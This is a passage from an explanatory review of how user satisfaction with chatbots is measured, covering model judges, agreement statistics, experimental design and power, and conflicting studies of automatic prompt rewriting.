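Wang, Guo and colleagues compared model judges' ratings with those of the people who had asked the questions. In this test, the judges had to predict each rating from the conversation up to and including the answer, without seeing the user's reaction. Among the judges given no information about the user, the one with a SPUR-style rubric had the lowest correlation with the users' ratings (0.13) but was the best at finding answers that users had rated 3 or lower.

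The researchers' own method first builds a description of the user. To predict someone's ratings of travel plans, a model reads that person's ratings of answers about recipes, gifts and courses. It compares answers rated 3 with those rated 4 to infer the person's minimum standard, and answers rated 4 with those rated 5 to infer what the person considers excellent. A judge then checks each new answer against the minimum standard and, if it passes, against the standard for excellence.

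The last step adjusts for how generously the person rates. The method ranks all the travel answers by the judge's scores, then assigns ratings in about the same proportions as the person's earlier ratings. If 60% of those earlier ratings were 5s, roughly the top 60% of the travel answers get a 5, however strict the judge was.

Across 6,474 answers from 90 users, the final scores correlated with the real ratings at 0.36. The description of the user improved the correlation more than the correction for generosity did. In a test with 20 users, the same judge's scores correlated at 0.14 without the description, 0.30 with it and 0.34 after the correction. A stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, reached 0.42.

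A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings, and it is barely above the 0.33 from copying one of the person's earlier scores. The more elaborate method was clearly better at finding dissatisfying answers, with an F1 of 0.37 against 0.24.

Wang, Guo and colleagues then used the judge to rank seven newer models in a benchmark called PersTurnBench. Each model wrote the next answer at 300 points in the recorded conversations, and the judge predicted the rating the original user would have given it. Kimi-k2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked highest, ahead of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No user read these answers. Averaging over 300 answers reduces the effect of the judge's random errors, but if the judge rates one model's style higher than users would, that model keeps its advantage in the average. The researchers recommend the benchmark for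 screening models before a study with real users, and it should not be used for more than that.

### When the reference ratings come from outsiders

Zhang and colleagues had no ratings from users. They had a DeepSeek reasoning model score the user's satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5 in 378 coding conversations from two public collections. Scores were highest for questions about databases (3.99) and lowest for debugging a configuration (2.69). Two experts and two graduate students then reviewed a sample of the conversations, and their judgements matched the model's in over 87% of cases. The reviewers, like the model, were reading strangers' conversations, so this agreement shows only that they and the model interpreted the conversations similarly. In a further test, students scored 112 whole conversations, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o tended to give higher scores than the students.

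A match rate also says little unless we know how much the scores varied. Krippendorff's alpha takes this into account:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the average squared difference between two ratings of the same answer. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, whichever answers they belong to. This version treats all steps on the scale as equal, and other versions weight them differently. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict, and negative if they agree less than that.

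Suppose two raters score ten answers. Both give the first nine a 4, but one gives the tenth a 4 and the other gives it a 3. They agree on 90% of the answers, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 1/10 = 0.1. The 20 ratings form 190 pairs. The 19 pairs that include the single 3 differ by one point, and the rest don't differ, so the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is 19/190 = 0.1. Alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, which is 0. The raters gave nearly every answer the same score, so they have not shown that they can tell a better answer from a worse one.

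*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher alpha, but again the reference ratings do not come from users. Its method, developed at Alibaba, predicts satisfaction from a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The method adds a positive ending to one copy of a conversation and a negative ending to another, then subtracts one set of hidden states from the other. Whatever reflects the topic should largely cancel out. A regression fitted to about 700 expert-scored conversations then turns the difference into a score from 1 to 5.

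On conversations not used to fit it, BoRP's scores agreed with the experts' at an alpha of 0.80. Qwen3-Max, a leading general model, reached 0.73 when asked to write out a score. A smaller version of BoRP also reached 0.73, so it can approximate these experts' scores for $4 per 100,000 conversations instead of $124.

The experts agreed at an alpha above 0.90, but they all used the same rubric, which Qwen3-Max had drafted and which was meant to make their scores consistent. If the rubric gives points for something users do not care about, every expert who follows it makes the same mistake, and alpha stays high.

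Even without a rubric, outside raters can make the same mistake because they all lack the same information. In this invented example, the user and two outside raters rate four replies to a request for dinner ideas.

| Reply | Outsider 1 | Outsider 2 | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed roast chicken recipe (the user has no oven) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Clear curry recipe | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| "Lentil soup?" (the user only wanted an idea) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
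| Recipe with no quantities or method | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the two outsiders, Dₒ is 0.25 and Dₑ is 6.54, so alpha is 0.96. Alpha is only 0.21 between the user and the first outsider, and 0.27 between the user and the second. Adding a hundred more outsiders would even out their individual quirks but wouldn't supply the user's knowledge of the oven.

Low agreement among outsiders is more informative because it limits how often they can be right. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose which system the user would find more satisfying, or "about the same". They agreed 47.4% of the time. Where they disagreed, at most one can have matched the user, so on average an annotator was right in at most 47.4 + 52.6/2 = 73.7% of cases. Model judges agreed with the annotators 59.0% of the time, more often than the annotators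 agreed with each other. This would be expected if the models chose much as a typical outsider would, regardless of what the user would have chosen.

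## Comparing answers within one person or between groups

Suppose a company wants to know whether users are more satisfied with its new assistant, A, than with its old one, B. It could have every participant plan one weekend with A and another with B, then rate both. This is a within-subject design because each participant experiences every condition. In a between-subjects design, each participant experiences only one, so the company would give A to half the participants and B to the rest, then compare the average ratings. The choice can affect the result. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, 2012) describes comparisons in economics and psychology in which the two designs sometimes gave consistent results and sometimes did not.

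### Why the within-subject design needs fewer people

Some people rate more generously than others, so a between-subjects study can favour assistant A only because its group happened to include more of the generous raters. When everyone rates both assistants, a generous person raises both scores and the difference between them stays the same.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the ratings, which is a measure of how widely they spread, and assume it is the same for both assistants. With n people in each group, the variance of each group's mean is σ²/n. The groups are independent, so the variance of the difference between their means is the sum:

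between-subjects: 2σ²/n

In the within-subject study, n people rate both assistants, and the researcher subtracts each person's rating of B from their rating of A. If ρ is the correlation between one person's two ratings, the variance of a single difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ). Averaging over n people gives:

within-subject: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

A within-subject study therefore needs fewer participants than a between-groups study, for two reasons. It removes the variance that a person's two ratings share, and because each person gives two ratings, n people provide as many ratings as 2n people would in a between-groups study.

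In this example, σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and the true difference is 0.3. The company wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, so if the assistants were equally good, it would wrongly conclude that they differ in 5% of studies. To reach 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so the standard error (the square root of the variance given above for each design) can be at most 0.3/2.80 = 0.107. The within-subject study needs 88 people, and the between-subjects study needs 350, with 175 in each group.

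*Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs* (Lakens, 2016) takes a shortcut from a textbook by Maxwell and Delaney: to find how many participants a within-subjects design needs, multiply the between-subjects total by (1 − ρ)/2. The reduction depends heavily on ρ, the correlation between each person's two measurements.

| Correlation between a person's two ratings | People needed, within-subject | People needed, between-subjects |
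|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | 350 |
| 0.27 | 128 | 350 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 350 |
| 0.75 | 44 | 350 |

List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, notes that between-subjects studies sometimes need four to eight times as many people as within-subjects studies. The formula gives these ratios for correlations of 0.5 and 0.75. Real correlations may be lower. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, calculated a closely related measure for 30 outcomes from published social-science studies and found a median of 0.27. A company that assumed 0.5 and got 0.27 would have recruited 40 too few people.

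Liu and Zhang also reanalysed an experiment in which 453 people said how much they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. The standard error was 0.033 using both of each person's answers and 0.070 using only the first, so asking the second question improved precision more than tripling the sample would have.

### Order, fatigue and carryover

According to List, a within-subject comparison needs three assumptions that a between-subjects comparison does not. Every participant must complete every condition, time alone must not change the ratings, and the first condition must not affect responses to the second.

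The first assumption fails if people who dislike B quit before they try A. Without their ratings of A, there is no difference to analyse for them, and B's average loses some of its lowest ratings. List suggests paying participants more towards the end, which keeps more of them in the study but may also keep people who are no longer attentive.

Fatigue and practice can violate the second assumption. By the second weekend plan, participants may be bored or may have learned to write better prompts. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which a random half of the participants start with A and the other half with B. Four assistants can be ordered in 24 ways, but a Latin square needs only four of those orders to put each assistant in each position once. In List's example of such a square, each condition also directly follows every other condition exactly once.

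Counterbalancing cancels the effect of going second only if that effect is the same for both assistants, so carryover that depends on which assistant came first remains. In the invented cases below, A's true lead is 0.3.

| What happens to second ratings | A's lead in first ratings | A's lead in second ratings | A's lead using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Boredom lowers them all by 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
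| B loses 0.2 after A, but A is unaffected after B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B loses 0.2 after A, and A gains 0.2 after B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Liu and Zhang define the carryover gap as the difference in average carryover between the two orders, and they prove that the combined estimate is off by half the gap. In the last row, the gap is 0.4, so the error is 0.2. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this error.

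Researchers often test whether the leads in the first and second ratings differ, and combine the ratings if they find no significant difference. Liu and Zhang show that this test is weak. In the welfare experiment, the smallest wording effect detectable from the first answers with 80% power was 0.20 points, but the smallest detectable carryover gap was 0.34 points. With a gap of 0.19 points, using this test to decide whether to combine the ratings produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect only 43% of the time.

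Liu and Zhang recommend reporting how large the gap would have to be to overturn the result. If the company's 88 participants put A ahead by 0.3 with a standard error of 0.107, a gap of about 0.18, or 60% of the estimated lead, would make the lead statistically insignificant. In the eight papers Liu and Zhang examined, the gap averaged 35% of the estimated effect, so the company's finding would remain significant with a typical gap but not with a large one. Analyzing only the first ratings would avoid carryover, but with 44 people per assistant, the analysis would have only about a 29% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3.

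Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, measured this trade-off in six political survey experiments with 13,163 people, randomly varying whether participants answered once or twice. Asking twice shrank the estimated effects by 20% on average and typically halved the standard errors. In the three experiments that showed everyone both conditions, the shrinkage was about 15% and could have been due to chance, and in one sample asking twice made an effect much larger. If A's apparent lead shrank from 0.3 to 0.24, the company would need 137 people instead of 88, still far fewer than 350. The company would also underestimate the lead, which matters if it wants to know whether A is worth its higher cost and not just whether A is better.

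### Contrast and guessing the purpose

People may judge an answer differently when they can compare it with another, as they did with dictionaries in Hsee's experiment, but users normally can't make that comparison. List cites a study by Gneezy in which people judged a car salesman's lie that cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Among those who read only about the $250 lie, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who read about both. The $250 lie probably seemed milder beside the $1,000 one. Similarly, a satisfactory answer may seem poor just after an excellent one.

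The company can reduce this contrast by giving each assistant a separate task and collecting the rating before the participant sees the other assistant. It then has to randomise which task goes with which assistant, because a weekend in Paris may be easier to plan than one in a small town. Participants will still remember the first assistant. A break of days or weeks may help, but List says the right length depends on the context. Researchers running drug trials can base the interval on how quickly a drug leaves the blood. It is hard to find a comparable measure of how long an impression lasts, so List suggests trying different intervals in a pilot study. A long break also gives people time to drop out. Spacing did not help within a single survey, where Jordan and colleagues found slightly more shrinkage when more questions separated the two measurements.

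The contrast effect is sometimes small enough to accept. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored translations out of 100, seeing one to four at a time. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score by only about half a point on average. With three on the screen, translators took 54 seconds per passage instead of 78 and disagreed less with one another. But they had the source text and detailed scoring guidelines, which gave them a standard for judging each translation on its own. Someone judging a weekend plan has neither, so seeing another plan may affect the rating more.

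When two answers appear together, their order can also affect the choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that human annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1%, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) randomised the order, which rules out that explanation, and found that people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while the model judge Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

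Randomizing the order of the answers keeps position bias from favoring either assistant overall, but it doesn't make people less biased. If 20% of people always pick the second answer and the rest prefer assistant A by 70% to 30%, A wins 66% of the comparisons instead of 70%.

A model judge can compare the same pair in both orders, which would be awkward with a person who remembers the first round. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses this to separate the real difference from the effect of order. Suppose a judge puts B ahead by 0.5 when B comes second, but by only 0.1 when B comes first. B's real lead is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, and coming second adds (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2.

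Participants who try two assistants may also guess that the company hopes the new one will win, and rate it generously to be helpful. Blinding means hiding which assistant is which, for example by giving both the same neutral name and interface. It works less well if one of them has a recognisable style, and it can't hide that there are two. List's preferred solution is a design in which people don't notice the comparison. A company could approximate this by switching assistants between a user's ordinary conversations, but it couldn't control what the user asked, and users might object if they found out.

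### Matching answers by length

The answers people compare usually differ in length. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), an explanation's word count had a correlation of 0.458 with people's ratings of it. If chatbot A writes more than chatbot B, a researcher may want to know whether people would still prefer A's answers at equal length. A common approach is to keep only pairs whose answers are about equally long, such as within 10% of each other.

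Comparing only answers of similar length changes the question. Suppose people compare assistants A and B on 1,000 prompts. A's answer is much longer on 600 of them, and A wins 65% of those comparisons. On the other 400, the lengths are similar and A wins 45%. A wins 57% overall, so people prefer it as it stands, but B wins when the lengths are similar. However, those 400 prompts are not a random selection. They may be mostly simple factual questions that both assistants answer in a sentence, so the result is only weak evidence of which assistant people would prefer for a travel plan if both wrote 300 words.

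Dropping answers can also undo the random assignment in a between-subjects study. If the researcher discards every answer over 200 words, A's group loses most of the people who asked complicated questions, while B's group keeps many of them, so the remaining groups are no longer comparable. Jordan and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own data. They separately analysed the participants who correctly reported whether their opinion had changed, but the treatment affected who reported correctly.

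Researchers can instead create answers that match, as *Pairwise or Pointwise?* did for quality. To match length, a researcher could ask both assistants for 150 words. This keeps every prompt in the study, but participants no longer see the answers that users would get. The limit could also remove a real advantage of A's longer answer, such as a useful warning.

### Choosing a test

The analysis has to fit the design. For the within-subject study, a paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, which for the company's 88 people gives 0.3/0.107 = 2.8. A test for separate groups would ignore that the same people gave both sets of ratings. Its standard error would be 0.151, and the chance of detecting the difference would fall from 80% to about 50%. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), which compares feedback from teaching assistants and a language model, uses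 paired t-tests where humans and a model judge rated the same feedback. To compare the two sources of feedback, it uses Welch's t-test, which is for separate groups and allows their variances to differ.

The paired test assumes that both orders are about equally common. When Liu and Zhang duplicated participants so that one order had twice as many as the other, the test's estimate was off by about 3%. A regression that includes the assistant, the round and the interaction between them avoided the error.

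A t-test also treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test relies less on the exact numbers, because it ranks the paired differences by size and then compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. It still ranks differences from different parts of the scale against each other, so it does not completely remove the problem. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) uses this test to compare models' and humans' ratings of the same papers.

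An ordinal model does. It assumes that each person has some underlying level of satisfaction, and that the ratings mark off ranges of it that need not be equally wide. In the common logistic version,

log odds(rating above k) = βx − cₖ

where x is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the cₖ are the boundaries between neighbouring ratings. If β is 0.7, the odds of a rating above 4 are e^0.7, or about twice, as high for A as for B, and so are the odds of a rating above 3 or above 2. That constant ratio is itself an assumption, and it fails if A produces both more 5s and more 1s. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a model of this kind to human ratings to explain how they differ from a model judge's scores.

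### Many ratings from one person

Suppose the company runs a between-subjects study in which 50 people use A and 50 use B, and each person rates ten answers. It now has 1,000 ratings but still only 100 people. If any two ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative is

1,000 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 182

With σ = 1 and a lead of 0.2 for A, the two calculations lead to opposite conclusions.

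| | Treating all 1,000 ratings as independent | Allowing for the 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of A's lead | 0.063 | 0.148 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.08 to 0.32 | −0.09 to 0.49 |
| p-value | 0.002 | 0.18 |

If the assistants were equally good, the first calculation would still show a significant difference about 40% of the time instead of 5%. Collecting more ratings from the same people would hardly help, because even a thousand ratings from each of 100 people would give no more information than 200 independent ratings. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) makes this point about its own experiment, which had ten people in each group and 12 measurements per person. The repeated tasks improved the estimate of how each person performed but did not add information about differences between people.

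In a within-subject study, the same mistake can make the result look less certain than it is. If each of the 100 people rated five answers from A and five from B, the true standard error could be as low as 0.045, because each person's general leniency cancels out. It would be higher if some people preferred A and others B. If these preferences had a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be about 0.067.

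The simplest solution is to average each person's ratings for each assistant and analyse the averages. A mixed model keeps the separate ratings:

rating = average + effect of assistant + person + question + remaining error

The "person" term accounts for how generously each person rates, and the "question" term accounts for how easy each question is to answer well. The question term matters because ratings of answers to the same question are also related. If all 100 people had rated answers to the same ten questions, A might have scored higher only because those ten suited it. The researcher can add another term for how much each person's preference between the assistants differs from the average.

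*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) shows how hard it is to include enough people and enough questions in one study. Each of its 47 participants rated ten models' answers to 62 questions, for a total of 29,140 ratings. A mixed-effects model used all of the ratings, but the direct comparisons between models had a sample size of 62, one for each question. The researchers could not get more than 47 volunteers because each had to complete 620 ratings within two to four weeks.

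## Original and rewritten prompts: two studies with opposite results

A prompt often leaves out something the chatbot needs to know. Prompt rewriting tries to fix this by changing the prompt, usually with a language model, before the chatbot answers. Two studies of whether it helps reached opposite results. Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models*, asked people to choose between an answer to their own prompt and an answer to a rewritten version, and they usually chose the answer to their own. Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, had a language model make a similar comparison for prompts from chat logs, and it picked the answer to the rewritten prompt about four times in five. The studies differ in many ways besides who judged the answers, so they cannot show that users and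 outside judges want different things.

### Users choosing between answers to their own prompts

Kim and colleagues found that misread intent was the most frequent cause of dissatisfaction with ChatGPT. Bodonhelyi and colleagues therefore expected a chatbot to give better answers if it first identified the kind of request. They listed 24 kinds, such as factual queries, troubleshooting and personal advice, and had GPT-4 write a template for each.

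Participants recruited online worked with either GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo. They read ten existing conversations from a public dataset and typed a message to continue each one. The model then classified the request, and the participant either agreed or picked another category from a list. Participants agreed with GPT-3.5's classification 75.28% of the time and with GPT-4's 89.64% of the time. After all ten conversations, participants saw two answers to their own messages, one to the original wording and one to the rewritten version, and chose the one they preferred. The answers appeared in random order without labels, and participants could not choose a tie.

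One participant typed "Please explore ethical considerations further" in a conversation about government by algorithm. Bodonhelyi and colleagues print this message and both answers but not the steps between them, which by their rules would have gone roughly like this:

1. The model corrects the English. This message needs no correction.
2. The model classifies the message, most likely as a moral or ethical query.
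3. The model summarises the conversation so far, perhaps as "algorithmic governance".
4. The program looks up the template for ethical queries, which asks for "a thoughtful examination and discussion" of the moral and ethical aspects of a topic.
5. The program puts the summary in front of the template: "In the context of algorithmic governance, engage in...".
6. The program combines this with the participant's message and sends the result to the model.

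The rewritten prompt adds only a topic that was already clear from the conversation and a request to be thoughtful, so the two answers are similar. One lists eight considerations and the other seven, and both cover privacy, transparency, accountability, bias and autonomy. One ends with a call for "a thoughtful examination", so it is probably the answer to the rewritten prompt. Because the answers are so similar, some choices between them were probably random, which moves the overall result towards 50%.

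### What the percentages show

Bodonhelyi and colleagues excluded people whose personal details did not match their recruitment records, who finished too quickly or who typed careless messages. That left 116 people who used GPT-3.5 and 95 who used GPT-4. They also omitted messages whose intent the model had misidentified and pairs of answers that differed by more than 10% in length. In the remaining comparisons, people chose the original answer 56.61% of the time with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.0067) and 53.50% of the time with GPT-4 (p = 0.0979). The GPT-4 result is not significant at the 5% level the researchers had set, but they conclude that users of both models preferred the original answers.

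The t-tests almost certainly used the kind of request, rather than the person, as the unit of analysis. A paired t-test has one fewer degree of freedom than it has pairs, and both published p-values fit 23 degrees of freedom, which matches the 24 kinds of request. If the pairs had been people, the published t-statistic for GPT-3.5 (2.9821, 116 people) would give a p-value of 0.0035, and the one for GPT-4 (1.7250, 95 people) would give 0.088. Neither matches the published value. The GPT-3.5 result therefore suggests that original answers were preferred fairly consistently across kinds of request, but it is weaker evidence that another 116 people would choose the same way.

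Answers to rewritten prompts did win for some kinds of request. With GPT-3.5, these were tutorials and learning support. With GPT-4, they were troubleshooting, idea generation, skill development, ethical queries, and questions about society and culture. No kind appears on both lists, and some were rare in the data, so these exceptions may well be due to chance.

The exclusions probably pushed the result in both directions. Leaving out misread intents helped the rewritten prompts, because a real system would have applied the wrong template to those messages. Matching the answers for length probably hurt the rewritten prompts, because many of the templates ask for a "comprehensive", "detailed" or "in-depth" response, and an answer can hardly give much more detail without being longer.

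Bodonhelyi and colleagues write that users' preference for the original answers, which the study found at least with GPT-3.5, raises questions about whether users can recognise accurate answers. That would be a concern if the rewritten answers had been more accurate, but nobody scored the answers for correctness. The study offers no evidence that the rewritten answers were more accurate, so it does not show that people preferred worse answers. The template for factual queries asked for references, but only 25.53% of GPT-3.5's answers to the rewritten prompts and 40.24% of GPT-4's contained any.

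Participants were more favourable to rewriting when the researchers asked about it directly. The researchers told them that the new answers had come from reformulated prompts and asked whether they would try the templates themselves. The average scores were 4.0 (GPT-3.5) and 3.8 (GPT-4) out of 5, where 4 meant "likely".

### Rewriting prompts that came before complaints

Sarkar and colleagues studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They used a model's labels to find messages in which the user seemed dissatisfied, then went back to the prompt that had produced the disappointing answer. One of these prompts was just "Ruleta Casino". Their five largest categories contained 4,927 conversations, of which 3,856 were about software and the rest about writing, technology and mathematics.

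A rewriter model read each prompt and the earlier conversation. It classified the prompt as needing no change, some change or heavy rewriting, and listed any assumptions it made about what the user wanted. It then wrote a new prompt without a template. A chatbot answered the new prompt, and gpt-4o compared this answer with the logged one on a 5-point scale. When gpt-4o was also the rewriter and the chatbot, the new answer won 79.61% of the comparisons and lost 19.12%. Its win rate ranged from 73.3% for writing to 86.8% for technology questions.

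Five of the paper's authors checked gpt-4o's scores on 100 conversations, with two people rating each one. The model gave one of the two extreme scores in 82% of cases and never gave a tie, while the people gave extreme scores in 12% of cases and ties in 23%. The raters were much less certain partly because they often could not tell which of two pieces of code was better just by reading them.

Sarkar and colleagues dropped the ties, reduced the other scores to wins and losses, and found that the human raters and gpt-4o agreed at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. If both favoured the new answer about 80% of the time, they agreed on roughly 88% of the 77 remaining conversations, or 67 of the original 100. The paper does not report how often the human raters preferred the new answers, so the figure of 79.61% is based on gpt-4o's ratings alone.

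The same raters scored how well each rewritten prompt kept the user's intent, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (exactly). The average score was 2.5 or 3 for 74% of the prompts, 2 for 21%, and lower for 5%. By these scores, about a quarter of the rewrites changed at least part of the request, though Sarkar and colleagues call the rewrites overwhelmingly intent-preserving. The raters could only infer the user's intent from the conversation. Some of the largest changes came when the rewriter turned a request for explicit material into something more acceptable.

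The raters found assumptions in 74 of the 100 rewrites and considered them very plausible in 65% of those cases. Rewrites with more plausible assumptions were not clearly more likely to win. This may be because the judge saw each answer with the prompt that produced it. Step-by-step instructions look appropriate below a prompt that asks for them, even if the user only wanted a formula to copy. A judge who saw the original prompt above both answers would have been more likely to notice a wrong assumption.

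### Why the results conflict

Who made the choice is only one of many differences between the studies.

| | Bodonhelyi and colleagues | Sarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who compared the answers | The person who wrote the prompt | gpt-4o, with a check by five authors |
| Why the person wrote the prompt | The study asked for it | Their own reasons |
| Which prompts | Those whose intent the model recognised | Those that came before signs of dissatisfaction |
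| How the prompt changed | Fixed template plus a summary | Free rewriting based on the conversation |
| Which model answered | The same one for both prompts | A new one for the rewritten prompt only |
| Length of the answers | Within 10% of each other | Not matched |
| Share of choices for the original | 56.61% and 53.50% | 19.12% with gpt-4o in every role |

The change of model may matter most. Sarkar and colleagues used the logged answers to the original prompts rather than generating new ones, and they do not say which models wrote them. WildChat's chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its creators published the collection in early May 2024, shortly before OpenAI released gpt-4o. The main result therefore almost certainly compares a newer model answering a rewritten prompt with an older model answering the original.

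Their tests with two small models show how much the answering model matters.

| Rewriter | Answering model | New answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | gpt-4o | 79.61% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | 36.49% |
| Llama-3-8B | gpt-4o | 58.90% |
| Ministral-3B | Ministral-3B | 42.63% |
| Ministral-3B | gpt-4o | 66.79% |

When a small model both rewrote and answered the prompts, the new answers usually lost to the logged ones. When gpt-4o answered the rewritten prompts instead, the win rate rose by 22 to 24 percentage points. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that small models can be effective rewriters, but acknowledge that part of the gain comes from gpt-4o's strength as a chatbot. The rewriter clearly matters too, since the win rate varied from 58.90% to 79.61% when gpt-4o wrote all the new answers. This variation could mean that good rewriting helps or that bad rewriting hurts. To tell which, we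 would need to know how often gpt-4o beats the logged answers when it receives the original prompts. If it won 85% of those comparisons, for example, even gpt-4o's own rewriting would be making its answers worse.

Choosing prompts that had already led to dissatisfaction also favours the new answers. Models usually give a different answer each time, so some disappointing answers are bad luck, and asking again would fix them. Suppose a model satisfies the user 90% of the time on half of all prompts and 50% of the time on the other half. If a researcher collects only the failures and sends the same prompts to the same model again, 57% of the new answers are satisfying. If a judge prefers a satisfying answer to an unsatisfying one and otherwise picks at random, the new answers win 78% of the comparisons, although neither the prompt nor the model has changed. I chose these numbers for illustration,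 so their closeness to the real result is not evidence that this effect explains it, but Sarkar and colleagues had no control that would rule it out.

*Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) similarly tests only code edits that had not given developers what they wanted, so the original prompts score zero by design. Automatic rewriting succeeded on 9 of 33 examples, but any new attempt could only match or beat the original score.

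Bodonhelyi and colleagues avoided both problems, since the same model answered both versions of a prompt and they did not look for prompts that had already failed. The study's weakness is that participants did not need the answers for a purpose of their own, such as persuading a landlord or fixing a program. Someone who continues a stranger's conversation about government by algorithm knows what they typed, but may know little more than an outside rater about what would make a good answer.

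The rewriting methods also differ. A template depends only on the kind of request, while free rewriting can add details from earlier messages. Consistent with this, gpt-4o's rewrites won 82.97% of the time in conversations of five or more turns and 78.27% in shorter ones. The gap was larger for gpt-4o-mini, at 81.16% against 68.15%. Newer models may also handle long conversations better than the models that wrote the logged answers, which could contribute to these gaps.

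### Automatic rewriting in image generation

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of a better model from that of better prompts. They gave 1,893 people a target image and had each person write at least ten prompts to recreate it. Each person used DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 secretly rewriting every prompt. Software measured how closely each generated image resembled the target.

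If Q is the quality of the result, the total gain from the newer model is

Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

and it splits into two parts:

effect of the model = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

effect of the prompts = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

Separating the model's contribution from that of the prompts requires the new model's results for the old prompts, so Jahani and colleagues submitted the DALL-E 2 users' prompts to DALL-E 3. Of the total gain in similarity of 0.0164, the model accounted for 0.0084 and the prompts for 0.0079, or about half each. Sarkar and colleagues don't have gpt-4o's answers to the original prompts, so nobody can split their result this way.

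Automatic rewriting made DALL-E 3 less useful for this task. Its advantage over DALL-E 2 fell from 0.0164 to 0.0069, a loss of 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues found that GPT-4's rewrites often added details or changed the wording in ways that did not suit the target. Users' tastes cannot explain this loss, because the target was fixed and software did the scoring.

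The result was different when another 1,857 people designed logos from a short brief. A model judge compared the logos, and automatic rewriting raised the quality score by 3.2%, with a confidence interval from −5.6% to 12.1%. The paper describes this as a modest improvement, but the interval includes zero, so there could easily have been no improvement. The newer model itself accounted for about 93% of the gain from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3. Jahani and colleagues also tried human judges, but on several briefs the judges agreed little more than chance would predict.

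These experiments used image generators that are now old, and they measured quality but not satisfaction. Still, they suggest why rewriting might help some chatbot users and annoy others. Someone who knows exactly what they want has more to lose from added details than someone open to ideas.

### Newer studies of users' own prompts

Users sometimes prefer answers to a prompt that someone else has improved. Sirnoorkar and Rebello (*Feedback That Clicks*, 2025) analysed responses from 1,235 physics students who had asked a chatbot for feedback on an argument they had written. Each student used their own prompt and two supplied ones, then ranked the three pieces of feedback by usefulness. Students "overwhelmingly" preferred feedback from the supplied prompts, especially the one that asked for the correct answer, the argument's strengths and weaknesses, and three ways to improve. One student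 chose the feedback from that prompt because only it pointed out that the argument was wrong.

But the students knew which prompt had produced which feedback, and may have expected their teachers' prompts to work better. The supplied prompts also described the physics problem, while only 61.8% of the students' own prompts both described the graph and included the argument. An automatic rewriter would not necessarily have had a description of the problem.

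Another approach is to help users improve their own prompts. Gutheil, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPilot*, randomly assigned 80 people to do three workplace writing tasks with or without an interactive prompting assistant. The median score for the work was 78.3 with the assistant and 61.7 without it (p = 0.045). People with the assistant also reported greater efficiency, ease of use and autonomy, so measured quality and users' opinions improved together. An interactive assistant can ask for missing information that an automatic rewriter would have to guess. Sarkar and colleagues likewise recommend that a chatbot ask a follow-up question early in a conversation, when it has little information.

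*Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) also compares direct prompting with prompts that users build with help from an assistant, but its pilot had only four participants, each with a different task and model. Each participant did their task both ways, using the assistant on the second day. Familiarity with the task seems more likely to favor the assistant, since people often do better the second time, although the paper argues that it would work against the assistant.

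None of these three studies repeats the blind choice between answers to an original and an automatically rewritten prompt.

### An experiment to separate the causes

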